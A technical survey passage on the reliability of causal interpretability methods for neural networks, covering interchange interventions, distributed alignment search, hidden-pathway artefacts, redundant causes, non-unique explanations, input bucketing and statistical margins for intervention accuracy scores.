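Liu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every prompt in the experiment, so the models' answers stayed the same. If a successful intervention stopped working when the researchers switched the pathways off, it had worked through the wrong mechanism. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she".

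Distance from natural activations was a poor warning sign that an intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. The researchers scored each distance measure by the chance that it ranks a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the pronoun task, two common measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the misleading interventions tended to stay closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did. On verb agreement, neither measure scored above 0.62.

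Liu and Chen got better results from a test further downstream. They reran each intervention while keeping later neurons within the ranges they have in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. Most of these scores rose to between 0.73 and 0.85 when the later activations were first moved towards similar natural ones, but the result for Qwen's pronouns was still no better than guessing.

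When the researchers trained DAS on the modified models, it readily used the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on pathways that pushed neurons outside their usual ranges. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly 100% to under 5%.

In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons leaving their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, when the researchers barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the variable, about 30% of its remaining successes on verb agreement at the final token showed this dependence. Ordinary searches may therefore rarely rely on such pathways, although the test could have missed pathways that keep each neuron within its usual range.

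### Three checks for artefacts

Researchers can start by comparing the changed activations with natural ones at the same site. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for three kinds of intervention on Gemma 3. The changed vectors were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the originals, and 90% of natural pairs had length ratios between 0.90 and 1.11. The cosine similarity between changed and original vectors was always above 0.99, but this offers limited reassurance because most pairs of natural vectors at these sites had a similarity of at least 0.997. Comparing token positions gave better evidence against general disruption, because the interventions shifted activations by similar amounts at several positions but had the expected effect at only one.

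This comparison can reveal large disruptions, but it can't rule out a hidden pathway. A large difference doesn't prove harm, since it may not affect what later layers compute. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags unusual activations and treats them as harmful if the intervention also has a sizeable effect. But a genuine intervention should also have a sizeable effect, so this rule can identify results to investigate but not which of them are wrong.

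Researchers can test for the disconnected part more directly by splitting the swapped direction and repeating the swap without the part that cannot reach the output. If the effect disappears, the original swap relied on information that the network does not read from that site. If the effect survives, this kind of illusion is less likely, but the swap may still activate another hidden pathway, as in the network with three units. The split is straightforward inside an MLP, where one matrix determines what reaches the output. In the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2, every direction is read by at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues could test only what three particular heads read. Researchers should also report whether they rescaled the parts, since rescaling alone changed the result for h₃ from 1.8 to 5.

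Repeating the search at neighbouring sites can show where a variable enters the network. In GPT-2, Wu and colleagues measured an IIA of about 11% for the name's position just before layer 8, 48% in that layer's attention output, and 69% in the residual stream after it. The MLP's input and output both scored 0%. This suggests that attention adds the variable and the MLP contributes little, which agrees with the circuit Wang and colleagues found.

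Agreement between neighbouring MLPs would be weaker evidence, because several MLPs between the same two groups of heads could all contain misleading directions. A low score at one site can also be misleading. When Wu and colleagues searched the attention heads in layer 8 one at a time, each scored 0%, even though the heads together carried the variable.

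## What can be missed when only some variables and inputs are tested?

A hypothesised algorithm can be wrong even if every swap uses only natural activations, opens no hidden pathway and produces the predicted output. The tested inputs may be too similar to distinguish it from a rival algorithm, or researchers may not have thought of the variables that best fit the model.

### Inputs that always change together

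*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1:

- h₁ = x₁
- h₂ = x₂
- output = h₁

The output depends on x₁ alone. Suppose we only use the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), so x₁ and x₂ always match. Someone proposes an algorithm that copies its input Y to a variable Z, and Z to the output. They pair Y with x₂ and Z with h₁. This pairing is wrong because x₂ has no effect on h₁.

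The usual tests don't reveal the mistake. The network and the algorithm give the same answer on both inputs, and copying h₁ from one run into the other changes the output as predicted, so IIA is 100%.

| Change to the run on (0, 0) | Network's output | Algorithm's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| set both inputs to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| copy h₁ from the run on (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| set x₂ alone to 1 | 0 | 1 |
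| set x₁ alone to 1 | 1 | 0 |

Either of the last two changes would expose the mistake, but both create an input outside the tested set.

The algorithm passes under the general definition of abstraction, in which ω covers only the interventions that the researcher includes, here the two complete inputs and changes to h₁. It fails under the stricter definition, constructive abstraction, which pairs Y with x₂ and treats x₁ as left over. Setting x₂ to 1 by itself then has to match setting Y to 1, and it doesn't. A researcher could make the algorithm pass again by treating (x₁, x₂) as a single input with two possible values, which the post allows. But Y would then stand for the whole input, so the abstraction would no longer identify x₂ as the part that matters.

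Swapping x₂ alone would therefore catch the mistake, but the standard experiment doesn't include that swap. In the 2025 definition by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, interchange interventions change only variables inside the network, not its inputs. These interventions leave only the step from the inputs to h₁ unchecked, and they can still catch some errors of this kind. If the researcher had paired Z with h₂, copying h₂ would have left the output at 0, and the test would have failed.

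Commenters on the post replied that an explanation can be reasonable even if it holds for only some inputs. Networks sometimes learn procedures that work on almost every input they receive but fail on specially constructed ones, and a description of what they do on typical inputs is still useful. Such an explanation should include its conditions, here that x₁ = x₂. The commenters also pointed out that one can always construct a second network that matches the first on every tested input but differs on an untested one.

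The post's author agrees with much of this but objects that the algorithm's account of the network is still wrong, even though its predictions are right under the condition x₁ = x₂. Even on (1, 1), it is x₁ that produces the output. The author also doubts that the problem has an easy fix. This network does have one, since constructive abstraction rejects the wrong pairing once x₁ and x₂ count as separate inputs. But that doesn't help a researcher who can't vary the two separately, or who hasn't noticed that there are two.

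Text datasets can have the same flaw. Suppose every film review in a dataset is positive and every restaurant review is negative. A direction that seems to carry sentiment might carry the topic instead. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) discuss this case in *Position* for a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them, however much data it has. Adding some negative film reviews would help, but someone first has to suspect that the topic matters.

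### When either of two causes is enough

When inputs are correlated, an irrelevant part can look like a cause. Tests can also miss a real cause if it is redundant. For example, suppose a network outputs "A or B", and both are true. Switching off either one alone changes nothing, because the other is enough.

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has two or more causes that would each have been enough to produce it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Each rock would have broken the bottle by itself, so it would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. If we define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock caused the bottle to break.

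The result depends on the starting point, as the table shows.

| Change | Output is "A or B" | Output is "A and B" |
|---|---|---|
| Both are on; switch A off | stays on | goes off |
| Both are off; switch A on | goes on | stays off |

Mueller therefore recommends testing a component both by removing its activation where it is present and by adding it where it is absent.

An algorithm that includes both A and B correctly predicts that switching off A alone does nothing. But if the network stores a second copy of a variable, swapping only one copy may not have the effect the algorithm predicts, and the researcher may reject a correct algorithm.

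Even when activations are continuous, the effect of a single cause can be too small to notice. Suppose a later unit computes sigmoid(4A + 4B − 2), where A and B are each 1 or 0. With both at 1, the unit's value is 0.998. Removing one lowers it by 0.12, while removing both lowers it by 0.88. Researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold, and a threshold of 0.2 would exclude both A and B if each is tested alone.

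In preemption, a related case, one cause prevents the other from acting. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, Billy's rock can't break it. The backup heads in GPT-2 small work roughly this way. Preemption is easier to detect than overdetermination because researchers can ablate the components they have already found and see whether others take over. With overdetermination, the first search may find nothing, so researchers have no obvious place to look next.

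Language models contain a lot of redundancy, but in 2024 Mueller knew of no proven case in a large model of simultaneous overdetermination, where several components act at once and each is enough to produce the output. When several components contribute to the same answer, their effects often add up, so testing each one separately can detect it. It is unclear whether missing components whose effects do not add up matters, but Mueller thinks it does, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Tests of single components would then be biased against finding the more redundant kinds.

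### Causes of causes

Mueller uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall to show that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks, and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking caused the survival, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the survival, because the hiker would have lived without it.

The same thing can happen in a network. Let v = u + k and output = v − u, where k comes from the input. Raising u by 3 raises v by 3, and raising v alone by 3 raises the output by 3. But raising u by 3 leaves the output at k, because u's direct effect on the output, −3, cancels its effect through v, +3.

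If A causes B and B causes C, A does not always cause C, but Joseph Halpern gave conditions that guarantee it does. It is enough that A can bring about every value of B and that every causal path from A to C passes through B. Single neurons and attention heads in a large network seldom meet these conditions, because information can usually flow around them. The whole residual stream after a layer is a bottleneck, but it is too large to interpret as one variable.

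A circuit that keeps only components with a sizeable effect on the output can omit the ones that explain how an important variable arises. Mueller found an example in a circuit that earlier researchers had built for how Pythia 70M continues numbered lists, such as "1, 2, 3" followed by "4". The circuit contained a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing leading into that feature. When Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target, he found a chain of earlier features. Those in the first layer respond to particular numbers, those in the next to sequences of numbers, and those in the one after that to increasing sequences.

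Researchers who locate a variable by swapping activations and then look for the components that compute it should measure effects on the variable itself, since some of those components may have little effect on the final answer. This search can also turn up features that reflect only the particular texts used, such as one that Mueller found for numbers inside citations.

### How the rest of the network changes a component's effect

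When researchers say how much a head contributes to an answer, they usually mean how far the correct answer's score falls when they patch the head's activations from a corrupted prompt into a run on the original (clean) prompt. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that this number mixes two quantities.

Write Y(m, r) for the score when the component takes its value from run m and the rest of the network processes prompt r. Then

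Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupt, clean) = [Y(clean, corrupt) − Y(corrupt, corrupt)] + I.

The left side is the usual patching result. The term in square brackets is the component's pure effect, which we get by restoring its clean value while everything else processes the corrupted prompt. I is the interaction, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the rest of the network. If we count "on" as 1 and "off" as 0, the table above gives 0 = 1 + (−1) for "A or B" and 1 = 0 + 1 for "A and B". Patching misses the cause in the "A or B" case because the interaction exactly cancels its pure effect.

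Interactions are hard to avoid in transformers because the residual stream carries information around every component, and later layers combine this information non-linearly with the component's output. The interaction is zero if the two effects add, and small if the clean and corrupted prompts produce similar activations.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small by patching result and again by pure effect, then measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical.

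| Task | Corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect objects | the two names exchanged | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | a pronoun or similar word changed | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | a different starting year | 0.513 |
| Indirect objects | three unrelated names | 0.509 |

Agreement was even weaker in larger models, falling to 0.15 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 on the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL.

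Neither ranking is fully reliable. When the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names, one of the heads that copy the remaining name to the output has the largest pure effect, 2.575. Its interaction is −2.281, so patching gives only 0.294 and ranks it twelfth. Ranking by pure effect misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Patching places nine of these heads, including the ones that support this detection, in the top 26, the size of the published circuit, while ranking by pure effect places only one of the nine there. Restoring one of these heads by itself has almost no effect because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name to detect.

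Groups of heads interact too. Ablating the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating only the heads outside the circuit lowered the preference by 1.44, so they helped when the circuit was intact, but they pushed the model towards the wrong name once the circuit was ablated. A single figure for how much those heads contribute would not show this reversal.

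A test that predicts exact outputs is less prone to this problem, because the hypothesised algorithm specifies the expected output for each base and source, including the effect of any interaction between its own variables. But researchers who choose sites by the size of their patching effects may discard the right ones before testing the hypothesis.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend measuring the interaction instead of trying to remove it. A large value is a sign that the conclusion depends on the prompts, or that a search through single components may have missed something. It doesn't identify the other components involved, so finding them may still require testing combinations. Benchmarks can also make the problem look smaller than it is. Researchers often evaluate circuit methods on small transformers compiled from short programs, and the interaction was practically zero throughout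 99 of 129 such transformers.

### Many explanations with perfect scores

Even if a researcher could avoid all of these problems by testing every component and every combination of inputs, more than one explanation might remain. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search almost completely.

Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes the "exclusive or" (XOR) of two inputs, A and B. They tested two algorithms for it:

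- **Either but not both:** work out "A or B" and "not both A and B", and output 1 if both are true.
- **One without the other:** work out "A without B" and "B without A", and output 1 if either is true.

The two algorithms have different internal variables. On the input (0, 0), the first algorithm's variables are 0 and 1, while the second's are both 0. Yet both algorithms reached an IIA of 100% in the same network. In total, the researchers found 159 perfect ways to pair the variables with groups of neurons. The theorem about unrestricted alignment maps does not explain this result, because the search did not rotate or otherwise transform the activations.

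Starting from circuits gave even more explanations. The network contained 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. For each circuit, the researchers looked for ways to label every neuron as a logic gate that were consistent with the circuit's activations. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts from algorithms, and from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts from circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect pairing, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the counts, but there was no clear further drop beyond four gates.

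Some of the explanations differ very little. In another XOR network, four of the 56 formulas that Méloux and colleagues tested had perfect scores. Two of the four use the same neurons and differ only in whether they call a neuron's value "A and B" or "not both A and B". The other two repeat a step that the simpler formulas do once. A person would probably regard all four as versions of "either but not both". The two algorithms in the main example conflict more seriously, because neither is a relabelling of the other.

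The small size of the task may be part of the cause. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are only 16 pairs of base and source inputs for each variable, and many hypotheses can fit so few results. Researchers have far more chances with a language model to find a pair on which two algorithms disagree. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish in larger models should show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, though they did not run the search for algorithms on that network.

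### Is one explanation enough?

One reply is that if several explanations predict a network's behaviour and let people control it equally well, a researcher can use whichever is most convenient. Physicists do this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

This reply is sound for the tested cases. Two algorithms with perfect scores must predict the same output for any swap they both cover, because both match the network. But their predictions may differ for untested inputs, or for what will happen after more training. Someone who wants an explanation that predicts those cases still has to choose between the two algorithms.

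Méloux and colleagues also consider stricter standards. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation. Another option is to require evidence that the components an explanation leaves out are irrelevant, as causal scrubbing does. They also suggest accepting an explanation only after it passes several different kinds of test. They leave open whether any standard could always identify a unique explanation.

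Joshi and colleagues take a middle position. They define an equivalence class as the set of hypotheses that can't be distinguished using the available evidence, and recommend claiming only what is the same throughout the class. For the XOR network with four successful formulas, the same neuron in the first hidden layer records whether A and B are both 1 in every formula. The formulas differ on whether the network uses one or both of the neurons that record "A or B". A researcher could report what the first neuron records with confidence, while leaving open whether the network uses both "A or B" neurons.

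### Comparing networks without naming their algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond to the same problem by asking whether two networks use the same algorithm, without trying to say what it is. In their definition, two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition compares whole families of networks, so it doesn't matter that one network fits many descriptions.

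Nobody can list every network in such a family, so their method, Congruity, uses a sample:

1. Take two networks and make variants of each by altering components that don't contribute to the behaviour. The variants should still use the original algorithm.
2. Measure how closely the activations of two networks resemble each other, by checking how well a linear map can turn one set into the other.
3. Find q, the share of comparisons in which a network is at least as close to its own variant as to the other network.
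4. Calculate congruity = 1 − |2q − 1|.

If the networks use the same algorithm, a network's own variants should be closer only about half the time, so q is about 0.5 and congruity is close to 1. If its own variants are always closer, q is 1 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and produced 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

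They then applied it to the indirect-object task, for which earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit and Pythia models share another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in design and training data, which may explain some of the gap. This is less of a concern for the sorting networks, because the variants of each algorithm had different designs. If such results hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one.

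Congruity still requires a circuit, because making the variants depends on knowing which components are irrelevant. For the indirect-object task, Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits. Whether networks count as using the same algorithm also depends on how much detail an interpretation includes. At the coarsest level, where the only step is from input to output, all networks that solve a task correctly use the same algorithm.

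### Who chooses the variables?

A test can support or count against the proposed variables, but it can't show that no better ones exist. Geiger and colleagues discuss a related example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, about a bird trained to peck at anything red. If we show it only crimson and blue targets, the hypotheses that it responds to crimson and that it responds to red both predict every peck. A scarlet target would distinguish them, but nobody will think to use one until they suspect that crimson is too narrow.

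The positional algorithm for lists of facts also had a weakness that became clear only when researchers tried longer lists. A low score also gives little guidance about what to try next. As Mueller notes, scores from distributed alignment search don't show how a hypothesis is wrong, which could make the hypothesis hard to improve when a model solves a task in an unfamiliar way.

Even a well-chosen variable does not show how the network computes it. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with bubble sort, which repeatedly goes through a list and exchanges neighbours that are in the wrong order. Starting from 4, 3, 1, 2, the first pass gives 3, 1, 2, 4 and the second gives 1, 2, 3, 4. One accurate abstraction keeps the list after each pass and drops the individual comparisons. A program could produce the same lists without exchanging neighbours, by keeping track of the largest number so far.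 Swapping the intermediate lists would not distinguish the two programs. A coarser abstraction keeps only the original list and the sorted one. All of these descriptions are true, and which one is useful depends on what a person wants to know.

This is one reason to regard the choice of variables as partly subjective. Another is that many of the variables people care about have no agreed definition. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made this point about obesity in 2016. Whether obesity shortens lives has no clear answer until someone specifies how a person's weight would change, since exercise, surgery and smoking can all reduce weight but have very different effects on health. In a language model, "the repeated name" is easy to define, but "honesty" and "helpfulness" are not. Similarly, two researchers who disagree about whether a vague answer counts as a refusal are testing different variables,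 even if they use the same word and change the same site.

No calculation can settle such a question, but researchers can make their choices easier to check by writing down what the variable means, having several people label examples, and publishing the instructions and labels with the results. They can also limit their conclusions to what the experiment tested. If changing a site alters how often a model refuses requests, Joshi and colleagues accept that the site affects refusal under the tested conditions. They reject the stronger claims that the site is the model's refusal mechanism, or that it will behave the same way on new prompts designed to get around refusals.

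In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand, and that how well an explanation fits a model is therefore well defined. This still allows a good deal of subjectivity. Once someone has fixed the variables, the inputs and the permitted alignment maps, IIA doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But a high IIA for one definition of refusal is no reason to prefer it to another definition that also scores well.

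## How should a score be read and reported?

Suppose a site has an IIA of 70% for some variable. Pîslar and colleagues point out that the number alone doesn't show whether the hypothesis is mostly right or completely misleading.

The pattern of failures can help a researcher interpret the score. Two experiments could both give an IIA of 50%. In the first, the inputs form two groups of equal size, and swaps always succeed within a group and always fail between groups. In the second, each swap succeeds or fails at random. If we test every pair of inputs in both directions, half the pairs succeed both ways in the first experiment, but only a quarter do in the second. The hypothesis in the first experiment probably leaves out whatever distinguishes the two groups, and a researcher can look for it.

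### Grouping inputs by which swaps succeed

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, turn this idea into a procedure:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly, so that a failed swap counts against the hypothesis and not against the model's ability.
2. Find a candidate site for the variable, for example with DAS.
3. Swap between every pair of inputs. Link two inputs if the swap gives the predicted output in both directions.
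4. Find a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs have a link. Set it aside, then look for another group among the remaining inputs.
5. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

Finding the largest group in which every pair has a link is NP-hard, so the search uses an approximate method. It starts from one of the ten inputs with the most links and keeps adding the input that leaves the group most densely linked. The 98% threshold allows a few failed swaps, unlike the stricter rule that Geiger and colleagues used for BERT.

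Swaps within a group are almost guaranteed to succeed, because the search chose members for which they do. The classifier is therefore an important check. If it can sort inputs that weren't used to form the groups, the groups probably reflect something about the model.

### How a score of 0.78 revealed a missing variable

Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on a logic task whose inputs are lists of six tokens. A is true if the third and fifth tokens differ, B if the first and sixth differ, and C if the second and fourth match. The correct answer is "(A and B) or C", and the model got 99.7% of the test inputs right. The formula "(A or C) and (B or C)" always gives the same answer, so the model might use either.

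The researchers deliberately started with a hypothesis that had no intermediate variables, only the final answer. DAS located the answer almost perfectly at the end of the prompt. It also found an earlier site, in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78.

At the earlier site, the inputs fell into two groups, one where "A and B" was false and one where it was true. As the table shows, we would expect this if the site carried C instead of the answer.

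| "A and B" in the base | "A and B" in the source | Predicted output if the site carries the answer | Output if the site carries C |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | source's C | source's C |
| true | true | true | true |
| false | true | true | source's C |
| true | false | source's C | true |

The last two columns always agree in the first two rows, but in the other two they agree only when the source's C is true. If A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time, "A and B" differs between the base and the source in 37.5% of pairs, and the swap fails in half of those pairs. A site that carries exactly C would therefore score about 81%, close to the observed 78%, while a site with no effect would score about 53%.

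Li and colleagues then added "A and B" as a variable to the hypothesis and searched for it. DAS found it almost perfectly at another token in layer 7, and less well at an earlier site in layer 5. When they grouped the inputs for that earlier site, A was false throughout the main group, which suggested that A was the next missing variable. Further searches found A at the layer 5 site and C at the first layer 7 site.

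They conclude that the model computes "(A and B) or C". The near-perfect match for "A and B" supports this, because the other formula never computes that value. Searching for "A or C", which only the other formula needs, would test that formula more directly.

### Positions in a list and languages of cities

The second experiment used Gemma 2 2B and lists of ten facts such as "John fills a cup with beer" to test the hypothesis that the model stores the position of the fact it needs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already plotted the results for each position and found that this mechanism works best near the ends of a list. Li and colleagues wanted to see whether their procedure would find the same pattern without position being specified in advance.

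Only 24% of the pairs had a link. The main group consisted mostly of questions about the first three facts and the last one, while questions about the other six facts mostly fell outside it. A simple rule that selected those four positions gave an IIA of 90% on new inputs. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features reached 98%, so position alone does not fully explain where the hypothesis works.

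The third experiment concerned the language spoken in a city, one of the attributes in RAVEL. Li and colleagues used multi-task DAS to find directions in Llama 3.1 8B that encode the language but no other attribute. On new pairs of cities, the IIA was only 14.3%, but it was about 98% among English-speaking cities and also among Spanish-speaking cities. The remaining cities formed a group with a very low score.

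The two high scores show that swapping these directions does little damage, but they are not evidence that the directions carry language. If the base and source cities are both English-speaking, the hypothesis predicts that the answer stays "English", so a swap that did nothing would pass. The swaps between languages are the real test, and most of them failed. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, that the search kept other attributes out of the directions it found but also lost most of the information about language.

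The logic task has the same weakness in one of its groups. When "A and B" is true, the answer is always "true", so swaps within that group cannot change it. In the other group, the answer varies with C, so successful swaps provide evidence. Anyone who reports a high score for a subset of inputs should therefore also report how often the algorithm predicted a change there.

The researcher still has to give the procedure a task and an initial hypothesis. Li and colleagues mostly tested hypotheses with one variable, and they expect large groups to be harder to find when several variables interact. Testing every pair of prompts also takes a lot of compute, since the 512 prompts in the list experiment give 261,632 swaps.

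### Using different algorithms for different inputs

If one algorithm fits only some inputs, another might fit the rest. In their study of three-number addition, Pîslar and colleagues combined several algorithms into one causal model that uses different variables for different inputs. For example, the combined model might compute a+b first when a is at most 3, compute b+c first when a is 4 to 6, and add all three numbers at once when a is larger.

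One hypothesis in the combination, that the site carries the complete sum, is always correct but explains very little. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model, and they define the strength of a combined hypothesis as the share of inputs assigned to any other algorithm. A researcher can always raise IIA by assigning more inputs to the trivial model, but the combined hypothesis then explains less about how the network works.

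To find the best combination of algorithms for describing GPT-2 small, one study tested every pair of the 1,000 possible inputs under each algorithm. It then set a minimum interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and gave each algorithm as many inputs as it could take without falling below it. At layer 7, combinations covered more inputs than any single algorithm when the minimum was between 90% and 100%. At 80%, single algorithms did just as well, so a minimum that low would have hidden the difference.

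They also trained GPT-2 small on logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". An algorithm can evaluate this from the innermost part outwards, or rewrite it as "X or not Y" first. At layer 10, no single algorithm perfectly explained more than about half of the 64 possible inputs. A combination of two variables, the operator in front of X and the result of applying it to X, explained 75%. This suggests that the network has already applied the operator by that layer for some inputs but not for others. Another combination explained 88%.

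A combined hypothesis has more ways to fit the data, so we should expect it to cover more inputs. The method also assigns inputs to algorithms after seeing which swaps succeed. It doesn't produce a rule for which algorithm applies when, so we can't use the combination to predict anything about inputs outside the set. A classifier like the one Li and colleagues trained could supply that rule. Dividing up the inputs also assumes that the network uses one algorithm at a time, but several seem to contribute to the same answer when the list of facts is long.

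### How many swaps are enough?

Many researchers who can test only a sample of the possible swaps publish the resulting IIA without a margin of error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* warns that unstable estimates of this kind can give people unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats every such score as an estimate of an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. Each trial gives a number from 0 to 1. For IIA, the number is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

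If the researcher draws n trials independently, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the sample average lies within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

Solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / 2ε².

For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05. The formula gives ln(40) / 0.005 ≈ 737.8, so the researcher needs 738 swaps. A margin of 0.01 at the same confidence would take 18,445 swaps.

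Hoeffding's inequality works for any score between 0 and 1, which makes it conservative. When each trial can only pass or fail, an exact binomial interval is often narrower. Suppose all 500 swaps in a sample succeed. Hoeffding's margin is about 0.06, so up to 6% of all swaps might still fail. The exact interval puts the failure rate below 1%.

Both calculations assume independent trials. The 261,632 swaps between 512 prompts are not independent, because each prompt takes part in 1,022 of them. If those prompts are unusual, running every swap between them does not correct for that.

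### Checking the results while the experiment runs

The figure of 738 applies only if the researcher fixes the number of swaps in advance. People often look at the score after 100 swaps, look again after 200, and stop when it seems good enough. Each look is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. Stopping when the score looks good also makes the estimate more likely to be too high.

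A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It gives an interval after every trial, and with 95% probability all of the intervals contain the true average, however long the experiment runs. One way to build it is to divide the 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points. At trial n, the allowance is

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²).

These allowances add up to δ. Putting δₙ into Hoeffding's formula gives a wider interval at each step. A margin of 0.05 now takes 4,172 trials instead of 738.

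Asiaee also uses a more efficient method based on betting. To test whether the true average could be 0.90, the method tracks the money of a hypothetical gambler who bets on each result at odds that would be fair if the average were 0.90. At fair odds, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, so if that happens, we can reject 0.90. Repeating the test for every possible average leaves an interval of plausible values. The interval narrows quickly when the results vary little, as they do when nearly every swap succeeds. In Asiaee's experiments, this usually cut the number of trials needed to confirm a high score by a factor of 10 to 30.

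The choice of interval can also affect whether a comparison is conclusive. For two ways of compressing a network, the estimated difference in score was 0.033. The Hoeffding sequence had a margin of 0.067, so the true difference could have been zero. The betting method's margin was 0.016, which was small enough to show that one way of compressing the network was better.

When a researcher searches many sites, the best of the noisy scores is probably too high. A simple correction is to divide δ by the number of sites. For the 168 residual-stream sites in the sentence about Mary and John, a margin of 0.05 would then take 1,763 swaps per site, even with a fixed sample size. Alternatively, the researcher can choose the site using one set of inputs and report its score on another.

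Researchers may also look for failures on purpose, as long as the final average accounts for it. If they suspect one kind of swap and test it four times as often as it should occur, each of those results should count a quarter as much.

### The same network can score 0.990 or 0.689

Asiaee's main experiment tested compressed networks instead of hypothesised algorithms. The original network recognises handwritten digits and has 512 units in its second hidden layer. One compressed version keeps only the 256 units whose activations vary most. Asiaee ran both networks on one image, replaced some of the retained units' activations with their values from another image, and checked whether the two networks' answers still matched.

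The score was 0.990 when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but fell to 0.689 when the chance was 50%. Both scores are accurate, but they are averages over different interventions. Someone who read only the first might trust the compressed network to respond like the original under any swap.

The choice of intervention can also change which explanation looks best. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size to test whether the one with the higher faithfulness score also reproduced the behaviour better on new examples. For one InterpBench model, the higher-scoring circuit did worse in 4.5% of comparisons when the replacement activations came from other prompts, 9.9% with mean ablation and 18.2% with zero ablation.

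No single intervention is right for every purpose. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several, from mild to severe. For interchange interventions on a language model, this could mean giving separate scores for source prompts that share the base prompt's template and for those that don't.

### What a margin of error leaves out

A narrow interval means that more swaps of the same kind would probably give a similar score, but it doesn't show whether the score supports the intended conclusion. Statisticians call the first problem estimation and the second identification.

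In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, swapping along the direction v has an IIA of exactly 100%, with no sampling error. Anyone who concludes from this score that x normally reaches the output along v is assuming that the swap doesn't open a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Running more swaps cannot test that assumption. Asiaee says that confidence intervals solve only the estimation problem.

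Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. They take economics as their model, where anyone who claims that a policy caused some effect usually has to state the assumptions behind that claim so that critics know what to challenge. For DAS, one assumption is that the search found a real correspondence rather than creating one.

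Lin and Liu looked at 30 interpretability papers and found none with a section devoted to identification assumptions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. They chose the papers by hand, so the sample may not represent the field. The two people who classified the papers saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they couldn't tell whether a paper had such a section. These two also often disagreed about whether an abstract partly disclosed the paper's assumptions.

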